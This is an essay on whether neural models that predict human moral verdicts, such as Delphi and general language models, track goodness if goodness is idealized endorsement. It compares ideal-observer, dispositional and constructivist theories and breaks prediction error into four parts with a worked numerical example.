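# Where a model of human moral verdicts still goes wrong if goodness is what people would endorse under ideal conditions

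## Predicting moral verdicts, and the idea that goodness is idealized endorsement

A descriptive value model is a neural network, or part of one, that predicts the moral verdicts people give, whether or not those verdicts are correct. A verdict is a person's judgement that an act or outcome is good, bad, right or wrong. A few research groups have built such models deliberately. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn to predict moral verdicts by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

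One family of theories in moral philosophy holds that an act is good just because people would approve of it under the right conditions. Even if such a theory is true, these models may not predict goodness well, because they learned from the approval of people in much worse conditions than the theory requires. Many of those people were judging short descriptions on a crowdsourcing site.

### Delphi

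The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, an open-source system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025), about three years after a public demo made it famous. Delphi takes a short piece of text and returns a moral verdict. For a situation, such as "killing a bear", it outputs a class (positive, discretionary or negative) and a few words of judgment, in this case "it's wrong". For an assertion, such as "women cannot be scientists", it outputs agreement or disagreement. Added context changes the verdict in sensible ways. For example, Delphi rates killing a bear as okay if it is done to save a child but wrong if it is done to please one.

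The network went through three rounds of training. Google first trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on general text. Further training on questions about everyday common sense turned it into a model called UNICORN. This second round matters because moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements from four existing datasets.

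The 1.7 million is a count of training items, and people made far fewer separate judgements. A typical source item is a rule of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Software negated each rule, so the collection held one item agreeing with the original and another disagreeing with the negation. Other items came from joining actions to contexts or rewording statements as questions. Some of the results are not moral judgements. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point to Delphi's output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Jiang's team included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who find no clear line between the conventional and the moral, but that defence does not cover allergies.

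Delphi scored 92.8 per cent on Norm Bank examples outside its training set. The paper presents this as the rate of agreement with crowdworkers' labels, but the measure was a little looser. Three crowdworkers judged each of Delphi's worded answers to 1,000 sampled items, and an answer passed if at least two found it plausible. Training on only 0.1 per cent of the data already gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, so the base network probably had much of the ability before this training.

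Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's design to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". He suggested putting many moral cases to many people and searching their answers for common patterns. Rawls never carried this out, and Delphi does something like it on a large scale. But Rawls wanted competent judges and considered judgements, and the Norm Bank has no close equivalent of either requirement. By 1971 he also held that people must revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang's team acknowledge that Delphi does not carry out both parts of this process. It learned from verdicts that people gave before any such revision, and revision might have changed some of them.

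The same point follows from the training objective. Training of this sort adjusts the network's probabilities p to minimize −Σ log p(j | s), summed over all the items, where s is a description of a situation and j is the judgement an annotator gave it. With enough data, the sum is smallest when p(j | s) matches the spread of the annotators' answers. Talat and colleagues observe that such a network can at best mimic a poll of that population at that time. The formula does not include what the same people would have said if they had known more facts.

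Talat's group go further and deny that such a system is descriptive, since an output like "it's wrong" is an instruction about what to do. They are right that users will take it as advice, but it is still a forecast of opinion, and we need to sort out its errors as a forecast.

### How well current models predict verdicts

The Delphi paper compared its network with general-purpose models, though those comparisons are now out of date. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 and GPT-4 scored 79.5. Jiang and colleagues concluded from these scores that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

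In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, one of the Norm Bank's source datasets, that seemed to require moral judgement and not just a feel for wording, and collected new labels from three annotators per item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, none of them a specialist moral predictor, matched the majority label between 88.3 and 88.9 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88.1 per cent of the time. Agreement with a majority is slightly different from agreement between individuals, and the items are not Delphi's, so the numbers don't rank the systems. They do put general models somewhere near the level of agreement among people.

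Models can predict an average rating better than individual people can. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 combinations of a behaviour and a setting, such as laughing at a job interview, which 555 Americans had rated for appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were, and GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent of participants. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the models were told to estimate the average while participants gave their own ratings. The norms also concern manners more than morals. Some errors were large. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 for reading in church, which participants rated 6.43 on average.

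Much of this skill comes from ordinary text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which each label is probable given the others and no two contradict. Without using any human labels, it recovered at least 81 per cent of the Norm Bank answers on a sample of 2,024 items. A simple prompt did worse, and barely beat chance with Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the models had learned information that the simple prompt did not fully elicit. Some of the accuracy may come from memorization, because newer models may have been trained on public ethics benchmarks, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts*.

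Average agreement with people hides some of the models' weaknesses. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models agree with people on dilemmas where people agree with each other, but fail to reproduce the spread of opinion where people are divided. Models also match people's reasons less closely than people match each other's. In the *Agreement Is Not Alignment* study, annotators picked the moral principles behind a verdict of "morally wrong". The overlap between two people (shared principles as a fraction of all those either one chose) averaged 0.42, and the overlap between a person and a model averaged 0.35. The difference is real but modest, since people's own reasons vary a lot.

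Studies of whistleblowing show a sharper difference between models and people. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models a story about a physician who finds a colleague billing for treatments that never happened. The models broadly matched people's ranking of the physician's character according to whether the physician stayed silent, reported internally, went to the regulator or went to the press. But they saw the whistleblower as kinder and less hostile than people did, and in four of the five models a hostile motive affected the judgement of character less than it did in people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, also judged motives more charitably than people did.

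This matters for predicting better-informed verdicts from present ones. If an observer learned that the physician was out to ruin a rival, the verdict might change, by an amount that depended on how much the motive counted. A model can match people's verdicts on the story as told and still mispredict their verdicts after they hear more. The open model that Wu and Shi examined most closely does respond to information about motive, however. In a parallel story about an insurance company, it almost never mentioned a hostile motive unprompted, but after one added sentence about a grudge it named one in 55 to 93 per cent of its completions.

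Hardly any of this research examines whether the human verdicts were good. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 test verdicts, and 52 score the model against a reference answer, often a crowd's. Such scores mostly measure fit error, the difference between the network's prediction and the pattern in the data it learned from. Fit error has become fairly small for everyday cases. Someone who thinks goodness depends on human responses might suppose little else could go wrong.

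### Goodness as idealized endorsement

Idealized endorsement is the approval people would give under specified better conditions, such as full information and impartiality. The identity claim is that being good is the same thing as having this approval. This is a response-dependent view, meaning that something is good because of the responses that certain beings have, or would have, to it. The main response-dependent views are ideal-observer, dispositional and constructivist theories, which differ over whose responses count and under which conditions.

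The dispute over the identity claim is about whether people's approval under ideal conditions makes something good or is a response to its goodness. Suppose that well-informed, impartial people would all approve of some rule for sharing out a scarce vaccine. On the identity claim, the rule is good because they would approve of it, so their approval could not be mistaken. A philosopher who rejects the claim can agree that they would all approve, but hold that they would do so because the rule is good and their information and impartiality helped them see it. Their approval would then be excellent evidence that the rule is good, but it could still be mistaken.

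House prices work in a similar way. Suppose the market value of a house is defined as what it would fetch in an open sale between informed parties. The price in such a sale would always be the market value, but a valuer could easily get it wrong. A valuer who learned the trade from asking prices in one suburb will be wrong about many houses, however closely the estimates track those asking prices.

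A network's predicted verdict on an act can differ from what people would endorse under ideal conditions, and that endorsement might in turn differ from the act's goodness. The claim that goodness is idealized endorsement rules out the second difference by definition, but it doesn't constrain the network's prediction. It does offer some assurance that human responses are the right kind of evidence, because it makes goodness a fact about how people would respond. How people respond today presumably has some bearing on that, though how much is an open question.

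### Two meanings of "human values"

A 2023 argument among AI safety researchers shows how easily people slide from M to E. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. MIRI researchers had described "value identification", the task of specifying a function that tells valuable outcomes from bad ones, as a serious obstacle. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could already do this "with fidelity approaching an average human", and do it openly when asked. He distinguished this from getting an AI to care about the answers, which he did not claim anyone had solved.

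The long discussion under the post repeatedly stalled because participants meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in a given situation. GPT-4 was a fair source on human values in this sense, as was any ordinary person. MIRI's side meant something closer to what its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. Working that out would take moral deliberation, with new concepts and considerations, and one participant compared the difficulty to that of making scientific discoveries.

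Barnett anticipated this objection. In his post, he reads Yudkowsky's older essays as being about judgements that ordinary people already make, and treats extrapolated volition as an aspiration well beyond what avoiding catastrophe requires. In the discussion, he granted that the full problem as Yudkowsky imagined it includes extrapolated volition, but maintained that an AI with a limited job needs much less. This seems right about limited jobs, and later models have strengthened the case that AI can predict what people say. But it doesn't help with the identity claim, which defines goodness by the extrapolated verdicts, because a function as good as an average person's judgement reproduces any verdicts that person would take back on reflection.

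John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* describes how a network might already have learned the better-informed standard and need only a little more training to use it. A network that learns to predict the world will form compact internal concepts for things that help with prediction, such as "tree", which in some image networks corresponds to a single neuron or a single direction in the network's activity. Wentworth put the chance that "human values" would have a similarly simple representation at about 70 per cent. The network is then trained further on human labels. These are only a proxy for values, but if they are noisy enough, the easiest way to predict them may be to reuse the existing concept of values. Wentworth gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working, and the whole path about 10 per cent.

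The plan needs labels that are good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them. A reader objected that a network that predicts the human world very well will also have a concept of what people *say* about values, and probably several, one for each sort of person who talks about them. Because the labels are things people said, these concepts will fit the labels better than the concept of values does, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that the labels will pick out one of them instead. Wentworth agreed, and said this worry was basically where the 10 to 20 per cent came from.

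Evidence since then suggests that models do have the rival concept, of what people say, and that it is very accurate. When Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give, its estimates were more accurate than any participant's. A test in the Delphi paper is more ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues checked whether Delphi affirmed basic human rights for 213 social groups, and it failed to in 1.3 per cent of cases. Rewording the statements from "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the failures to 0.2 per cent. They take this as a sign that the network has learned human aspirations. Perhaps it has, but people also write down their aspirations, so a good model of what people write would show the same improvement.

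A later review of Wentworth's essay drew much the same distinction that the identity claim requires, between values "as people use the term" and values as an ideal philosopher would define them after very long reflection. The reviewer thought the first kind were easy for a language model to find but a contradictory mess. Shown ten examples of the second kind, the reviewer would not have recognized what they had in common. If that is right, nobody can simply label a training set with idealized verdicts, and the network has to be trained on actual ones.

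Even a perfectly fitted network can then differ from idealized endorsement because of four errors. The idealization gap is the difference between the verdicts people sincerely hold now and those they would hold under ideal conditions. Misreport is the difference between the verdict a person holds and the one they write down, whatever the motive. Sampling skew is the difference between the mix of people in the data and the mix in the constituency, the people whose responses count towards goodness on a given view. The last error arises when the aggregation rule used to combine many verdicts into one training label, such as a majority vote, an average or a demand for unanimity, differs from the rule that the view of goodness calls for.

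## What each view says makes something good

All four errors are measured against a standard, which is whatever makes a thing good on a given view. A response-dependent view specifies whose responses count, what kind of response counts, under which conditions, and how the responses combine. Such views differ on each of these points, so the same prediction can be correct on one view and badly wrong on another, even when nobody disputes what the network learned or from whom.

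The philosopher David Lewis raised a useful set of questions for comparing these views in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989). He starts from the rough formula that values are the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then asks what attitude valuing is, what category of thing it applies to, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. His last question is about modal status, meaning roughly whether the link between value and our dispositions holds necessarily. Lewis thought his theory did not quite imply that cruelty would have been good if people had evolved to enjoy it, but that it came "too close for comfort".

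Modal status matters less for a network, which learns from the people who actually exist. A more pressing matter is how the responses of several people combine into one, so that takes fifth place here. With all five answers filled in, a standard has the form

G(x) = A{ Rᵢ(x, C) : i in P }

where x is the thing under judgement, C is the set of ideal conditions, P is the constituency, Rᵢ(x, C) is the response that member i would have to x under those conditions, and A is the aggregation rule. A predicted verdict on x is in error if it differs from G(x).

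Suppose a shopper buys a cheap supermarket chicken that spent its life in a crowded shed, when lentils would have made a good dinner. A network trained on everyday verdicts outputs "it's okay". We can test each view by asking what would have to be true for the right answer to be "it's wrong".

### Ideal observers

Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern answer in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). In his analysis, calling an act right or wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This applies the identity claim to rightness. Kawall notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) that, on such a view, acts are right because the observer would approve of them.

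Firth gave his observer six traits. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts, so it knows how the bird's legs felt at six weeks and what the farmer earned. Firth left out ethical facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of a being who already knows which acts are right. The observer is also omnipercipient, so it can vividly imagine all these facts at once, including what each experience is like. It is disinterested, with no stake in particular people or things, such as shares in the poultry company. It is dispassionate, so it has no emotions towards particular individuals, such as a grudge against the farmer. It reacts consistently to similar cases. Firth remarked that a plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", but its sixth trait is that it is a normal human being in every other respect.

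On this view, the shopper did wrong if any such observer would disapprove of the purchase. An omniscient and omnipercipient observer would vividly imagine the bird's suffering, and so would probably disapprove. But disinterestedness only removes attachments to particular individuals, and a general preference for human beings over chickens is not obviously such an attachment. It might even count as normal. Anyone who finds the observer's verdict obvious is probably relying on a private opinion about what counts as normal.

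Firth's theory is absolutist because its definition does not mention the speaker or the speaker's culture. "Buying this chicken is wrong" therefore cannot be true when a vegetarian says it and false when a butcher does. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this is a strength of the theory, since it explains how people from different communities can really disagree rather than just describe themselves. As the title indicates, an absolutist theory can also be dispositional. Firth's is, because it concerns how an observer would react, but philosophers usually keep the word for theories about the dispositions of people more like ourselves.

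Firth's definition depends on the reactions of every possible being with the six traits, and no actual person is one of them. Because he writes "any" such being, an act is right or wrong only if they would all react to it the same way. If two of them would react in opposite ways to buying the chicken, the purchase is neither right nor wrong.

Richard Brandt, who took up the theory in the 1950s, was readier to let observers differ and required less of them. His qualified judge knows the relevant facts, is impartial, is in a normal state of mind, and has attitudes that fit a consistent and general set of principles. Ben-Moshe notes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth used the observer mainly to analyse what moral words mean, whereas Brandt used it mainly to test whether a moral judgement is correct. Brandt had done fieldwork among the Hopi in Arizona and reported that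 children there played so roughly with captured birds that few birds survived, and that adults did not much mind. He looked for a difference in factual belief that would explain why his own reaction differed, but found none. If such a difference in reaction can survive full information and impartiality, then "it's wrong" may be correct in the chicken case for one group of qualified judges and incorrect for another.

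Brandt thought ideal observer theories had much in their favor. The merits Kawall quotes from him include explaining why people want advice from someone knowledgeable and impartial, and why they give up old opinions that they trace to self-interest or ignorance. A common complaint is that nobody could find out what an omniscient being would feel. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, writing about Hume, raised the worry that people cannot take up the observer's position or even begin to anticipate its reactions, because it would take account of subtle, long-term effects that nobody knows about.

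Kawall replies that predicting how someone will react does not require having their abilities. A zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Reliable predictions also do not require certainty. The observer's reaction to a white lie might conceivably depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given a reason to think so. This reply seems right, and it applies to a network as much as to a person. But Kawall also relies on the claim that people are adequately informed and decent enough in most situations. That claim does not fit buying supermarket chicken well, because most shoppers have never seen the inside of a chicken shed.

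Ben-Moshe thinks Firth made the observer too remote from human beings and returns to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, which people build from ordinary life. They learn to see their own conduct through other people's eyes. Then they notice that the people watching them are often ignorant or self-interested, so they imagine a spectator who is neither. On Ben-Moshe's reading, this happens in two stages. In the first, the spectator of a particular society corrects for misinformation and selfishness but may keep the society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, for example, it might weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only other slaveholders. In the second, a universal spectator considers everyone the act affects, though "everyone" still means people. To reach a verdict on the chicken for the chicken's own sake, the spectator would need a third stage, or sympathy for animals from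 the start.

### Dispositions to value

On Lewis's theory, what is good depends on what we would value if we improved in one fairly modest way. Nolan describes the details in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021). For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A man who smells bacon may want it badly but wish he didn't. He desires the bacon without valuing it, so his desire has no bearing on whether bacon is good.

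Lewis's ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as vividly and thoroughly as possible what something would be like. This is close to part of Firth's omnipercipience, but Lewis does not require the impartiality that Firth's observer has. He was unlikely to require it, since, as Nolan records, he called universalistic ethics a betrayal of "our particular affections".

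His answer to "who are we?" depends on how widely the disposition is shared. If everyone would desire to desire something after full acquaintance with it, then a person who calls it a value speaks for everyone. If hardly anyone else would, that person may be speaking only for himself. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats such failures to converge as a recurring problem for theories of this type, because it is unclear whether each group then has its own values or nobody has any.

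The theory is subjective in the sense that it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but Lewis denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. A whole country can be wrong about the value of something if nobody in it has properly imagined it.

Lewis's definition does not directly tell us whether the shopper acted wrongly. It covers values of all kinds, where being a value is more or less being good, but not right and wrong acts. Lewis also rejected the obvious link between the two, consequentialism, which is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He called it "all wrong as everyday ethics". Suppose we fully imagined both the bird's six weeks in the shed and feeding a family on very little money, and ended up wanting to want a world without such sheds. The end of factory farming would then be a value, but that would not settle whether this shopper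 did anything wrong.

Nolan finds a possible link between value and wrongness in two letters that Lewis wrote to the philosopher Philip Pettit in 1991. Lewis distinguishes trying to have a valuable trait oneself from trying to spread it. A person can pursue loyalty by being loyal, without working to maximize loyalty in the world. Nolan tentatively reads Lewis as giving a central place to values of the first sort, and not paying for cruelty might be one of them. In that case, the purchase would be wrong, or something near it, if full acquaintance would lead us to want to be people who want not to pay for this. A network that outputs one word about the purchase shows none of these steps, and on Lewis's theory each of them could hold or fail.

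Michael Smith's contribution to the same 1989 symposium (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*) is directly about rightness. On his account, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, on which an act that would relieve someone's pain is desirable, at least so far as that consideration goes. Whether the principle bears on the chicken depends on whether "someone" includes birds and whether leaving one chicken on the shelf would spare any bird pain. The second question is factual, and shoppers and economists may well be mistaken about it.

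Smith expects rational agents to agree about such principles, and he explains why by comparing moral concern with love of a city. Someone who loves Leningrad because they grew up there has no grounds for disapproving of a Berliner who loves Berlin. But people who care about justice think that those who don't are making a mistake. If moral concern were only a product of upbringing, their disapproval would be as silly as the Leningrader's would be. Smith concludes that people who hold moral beliefs take them to be supported by reasons that would move any rational creature, though he acknowledges that this doesn't show such reasons exist.

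In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith built this expectation into the standard by holding that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that "everyone" must include all possible rational beings, not just people who exist. If all actual people happened to desire only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, and other possible people would agree on something else.

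In the shorter formula of Smith (2009), the question is what a person would want to be the case in given circumstances if fully rational. The fully rational self gives advice about the actual person's circumstances and is not an example to copy. A perfectly rational agent has no use for written reminders but would want a forgetful counterpart to write some. Similarly, advice to the shopper has to allow for the possibility that they are short of money and don't know how to cook lentils.

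On this version, "it's wrong" is true of the purchase only if every possible fully rational agent would want the shopper, in the shopper's circumstances, not to make it. Smith now thinks his 1994 argument for expecting such agreement failed, because he could not say which reasoners were ideal without assuming what they would agree on. He still requires agreement, but now argues for it from the nature of agency, aiming to show that all possible reflective agents have the same obligations.

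### Procedures and standpoints

On constructivist views, the response that counts is a judgement or agreement reached by reasoning, and feeling plays a smaller part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that if there are normative truths, they do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. Some constructivists apply this to all reasons for action, others only to morality or part of it.

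Rawls introduced the term "constructivism" into moral theory in lectures he gave in 1980. He thought of objectivity as a practical need, because citizens with incompatible moral views have to live under common arrangements. If they all appeal to an independent moral truth, each side ends up accusing the other of failing to see it. Rawls wanted a fair way of reasoning whose results everyone could accept.

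Rawls is known for the original position, a procedure from *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Imaginary parties choose principles for the basic institutions of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents, religion or aims in life. Because none of them knows anything that would set them apart, they all have the same reasons and choose unanimously. On this view, principles of justice are correct because the parties would choose them. Rawls used reflective equilibrium to settle how to describe the parties' situation, so considered judgements about justice also play an indirect role.

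This procedure gives no direct verdict on the shopper, because it produces principles for institutions, not for single purchases. The parties also represent only human beings. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but he placed the subject outside his theory of justice. Mark Rowlands later proposed hiding the parties' species from them too. Parties who might turn out to be broiler chickens would presumably care how chickens are housed, and they would probably choose a principle against such farming. Perhaps a duty not to support it would follow. But this amends Rawls's procedure, so a network that predicted the amended verdict would not necessarily be predicting Rawls's.

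In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement among people seeking such principles. The test compares each person's objection to a principle with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Small complaints from many people do not add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint, so anyone with a strong enough objection can in effect veto a principle.

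Chickens cannot reject principles, so Scanlon considers letting trustees object on their behalf. He also allows that animal suffering gives people reasons outside what they owe to each other. With trustees, the purchase is wrong if the birds' objection to a principle allowing it is stronger than shoppers' objections to a principle forbidding it. Without trustees, the objections must come from humans, perhaps slaughterhouse workers or people who live downwind. The two versions could easily give different verdicts.

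Scanlon's account is only partly response-dependent. He does not think facts about reasons depend on anyone's agreement, so whether an objection is reasonable does not depend on how many people would accept it. An accurate survey of the objections people raise could still miss the reasonable ones.

Sharon Street holds that a judgement about what an agent ought to do is true for that agent if it follows from the agent's practical standpoint (the whole set of the agent's values) together with the non-evaluative facts, whether or not other people would agree. Suppose the shopper thinks animal suffering is terrible and would never hurt a dog, but has no idea how the chicken lived and says the purchase is fine. By the shopper's values, the purchase may well be wrong, since those values and the facts about the shed count against it. For another shopper, who knows the facts and coherently does not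 care about animals, the same purchase isn't wrong. Street accepts that even a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else would have reason to do it.

Other constructivists deny that coherent standpoints can differ so much. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues that anyone who values themselves as, say, an artist or a friend is committed to valuing humanity in themselves and in everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "humanity" here means the capacity for rationality. Her argument, if it works, gives all shoppers a common morality, but it would need a further step to extend moral concern to the chicken.

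### Evidence errors and target errors

A valuer estimating what a house would fetch in an open sale will get the price wrong if they miss a rotten roof. If they instead work out what the house would earn in rent, they may get the rent right, but they have answered a different question, and inspecting the roof more closely will not fix that.

A target error changes one of the settings R, x, C, P or A in the formula, so the model tracks a different standard from the one a view specifies. An evidence error gives the network poor information about what those settings produce, but it doesn't change the settings or the standard, which is fixed independently of the data.

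Whether a flaw in the data is an evidence error or a target error depends on the theory of goodness. Suppose a network learns about eating meat only from Americans' verdicts, so its data leave out India's many vegetarians. For Firth, people's verdicts are evidence of how an ideal observer would react. Leaving out Indians loses some useful evidence, perhaps from the people most likely to have noticed something about animals, but it cannot change the observer's reaction, so the skew is an evidence error. On Lewis's theory, with "we" taken to mean humanity, what the missing people would value is part of what makes eating meat good or bad. A network trained without them tracks what Americans would value, so the same skew is a target error.

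If the Americans in the data became as informed, imaginative and impartial as the view requires, and the network predicted their new verdicts perfectly, leaving Indians out of the data might still cause error. It would cause none if Firth is right that any ideal observer would react in the same way, because idealized Americans would then give the same verdicts as idealized Indians. On the Lewis view, the error could be as large as before, since idealized Indians may still desire to desire something else. And if the speaker is an American who means by "we" only people with similar dispositions, leaving Indians out may not be an error.

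Majority voting is similar. Suppose three annotators call the purchase okay and two call it wrong, so the training label is "okay". Firth could treat the vote as a sensible way to pool fallible judgments about the observer's reaction, and a mistaken majority would then be an evidence error. For Scanlon, counting votes is the wrong method, because one of the two dissenters may have an objection that nobody could reasonably dismiss, and that objection would settle the matter. Training a network to predict majorities therefore puts a different A into the formula, which is a target error even if every annotator was well informed and sincere.

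The type of response is easier to overlook. The bacon lover who wishes he didn't want bacon might say in a survey that eating it is fine. A network trained on many such verdicts, even one that predicts how they would change with better information, predicts idealized approval, which is roughly what Firth's and Brandt's theories call for. Lewis's theory depends on what the bacon lover would desire to desire, and people's approval of an act is at best a clue to that. A network that treats approval as the answer therefore makes a target error on Lewis's theory.

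More data of the same sort will not remove either kind of error if the flaw is systematic. Better information about the people in the data, such as what they would say after visiting the shed, can reduce an evidence error. Correcting a target error requires changing what the network is trained to predict, which first requires choosing among the answers in this table.

| View | What response | To what | Under which conditions | Whose | How responses combine |
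|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Approval or disapproval | Acts and anything else open to ethical judgement | Omniscience about non-ethical facts, omnipercipience, disinterest, dispassion, consistency, otherwise normal | Every possible being with these traits | All must react alike |
| Brandt's qualified judge | Approval or disapproval | Mainly acts | Relevant facts, impartiality, normal state of mind, consistent and general attitudes | People who meet the conditions | No need for all to agree; a verdict may hold for one group only |
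| Lewis's dispositional theory | Desiring to desire | Values of any kind, not acts alone | Full imaginative acquaintance | "We", which may shrink to the speaker | A disposition the group shares |
| Smith's dispositional theory | Desire | What to do in the agent's actual circumstances | Full rationality | Every possible rational agent | All must converge |
| Rawls's original position | Choice of principles | Basic institutions of a society | Ignorance of one's own place in it | Parties who represent citizens | Unanimous choice |
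| Scanlon's contractualism | Reasonable rejection of principles | Rules for individual conduct | Informed, unforced search for agreement | Everyone to whom people owe a justification, perhaps with trustees for animals | One strong enough objection is a veto |
| Street's constructivism | Judgement that follows from the agent's values | Whatever the agent has to decide | Coherence and correct non-evaluative facts | Each agent separately | They don't |

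## Splitting the total error into its parts

Suppose a descriptive value model predicts that 62 per cent of people call eating meat wrong, and that 70 per cent of the constituency would call it wrong under ideal conditions. Suppose also that an act is wrong if most of the constituency would call it wrong under those conditions. No view in the table above uses a simple majority, but people who build datasets often do, and it keeps the arithmetic short. The model's total error is 62 − 70 = −8 points, which is the sum of four parts, one of them three times as large as the total.

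### A worked example

In this imaginary example, the constituency consists of two groups of equal size, A and B. Members of A write more, so they produced 80 per cent of the network's training text, and B produced the other 20 per cent. The groups also differ in how many members write that meat-eating is wrong, how many sincerely think so, and how many would think so under ideal conditions.

| Share calling meat-eating wrong | Group A | Group B | Mixed as in the text (80/20) | Mixed as in the constituency (50/50) |
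|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 70% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Sincere | 60% | 30% | 54% | 45% |
| Idealized | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |

The network learned from reported verdicts in the text's mix, which come to 60 per cent. The standard depends on idealized verdicts in the constituency's mix, which come to 70. Write r, s and z for the reported, sincere and idealized shares, D for the mix of people in the data, and P for the mix in the constituency. If M is the model's prediction, then

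M − z(P) = [M − r(D)] + [r(D) − s(D)] + [s(D) − s(P)] + [s(P) − z(P)]

Each term between M and z(P) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. In the example, the four brackets are:

- fit error: 62 − 60 = +2 points
- misreport: 60 − 54 = +6 points
- sampling skew: 54 − 45 = +9 points
- idealization gap: 45 − 70 = −25 points

The aggregation rule then turns the share into a verdict. Under majority rule, 62 and 70 per cent both give "wrong", so the model reaches the correct verdict despite the error in its predicted share. Under a unanimity rule, an idealized split of 70 to 30 gives no verdict, so a verdict of "wrong" would be an error even if the model had predicted the share exactly.

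The four parts add up to 42 points if we ignore their signs, but they mostly cancel. If the idealized share had been 62 per cent, the idealization gap would have been −17, which would have offset the other three errors and made the model exactly right. So when a model agrees with a verdict that we have independent reason to trust, we can't infer that any of the parts is small.

Because the errors partly cancel, correcting only some of them can also make the prediction worse. If an engineer corrects the sampling skew by giving B's text more weight, until each group counts for half, the reported share falls to 45 per cent. The model then predicts 47 if the fit error stays at +2. That is below half, so the verdict changes from "wrong", which was correct, to "not wrong". Removing only the fit error moves the prediction from 62 to 60, which is also further from 70. Removing every error except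 the idealization gap gives 45 per cent, roughly tripling the total error. This doesn't justify keeping a skewed sample, but judging whether a correction will help requires at least a rough idea of the direction of the largest remaining error.

The sizes of the parts depend on the order in which we correct them. Group A overstates its opposition to meat by 10 points, and group B understates its own by 10. The text is 80% group A and 20% group B, so misreport comes to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If we correct misreport first and sampling second, misreport accounts for 6 points and sampling for 9. If we correct the sampling first, the mix becomes even and the two groups' misreports cancel, so sampling accounts for all 15 points and misreport for none. If we correct misreport, then idealize the verdicts, and correct the sampling last, sampling accounts for 6 points and the idealization gap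 for −22.

None of these orders is the right one. Averaging over the three gives 4 points for misreport, 10 for sampling and −24 for idealization, but no actual repair would produce those changes. It makes more sense to ask how a particular repair would change the current data. If the same writers were candid, the reported share would fall by 6 points, but if the sample were already balanced, candour would leave the share unchanged.

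### Total survey error

Survey researchers have a similar problem, and since the 1940s they have developed a framework for it called total survey error. *The total survey error framework*, a section of the book *Bit by Bit*, divides the errors by source. Representation errors come from whom the researchers talk to, and measurement errors come from what they infer from the answers. Either a bad sample or bad questions is enough to produce a bad estimate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists the usual components: coverage, sampling and nonresponse under representation, and validity, measurement error and processing under measurement.

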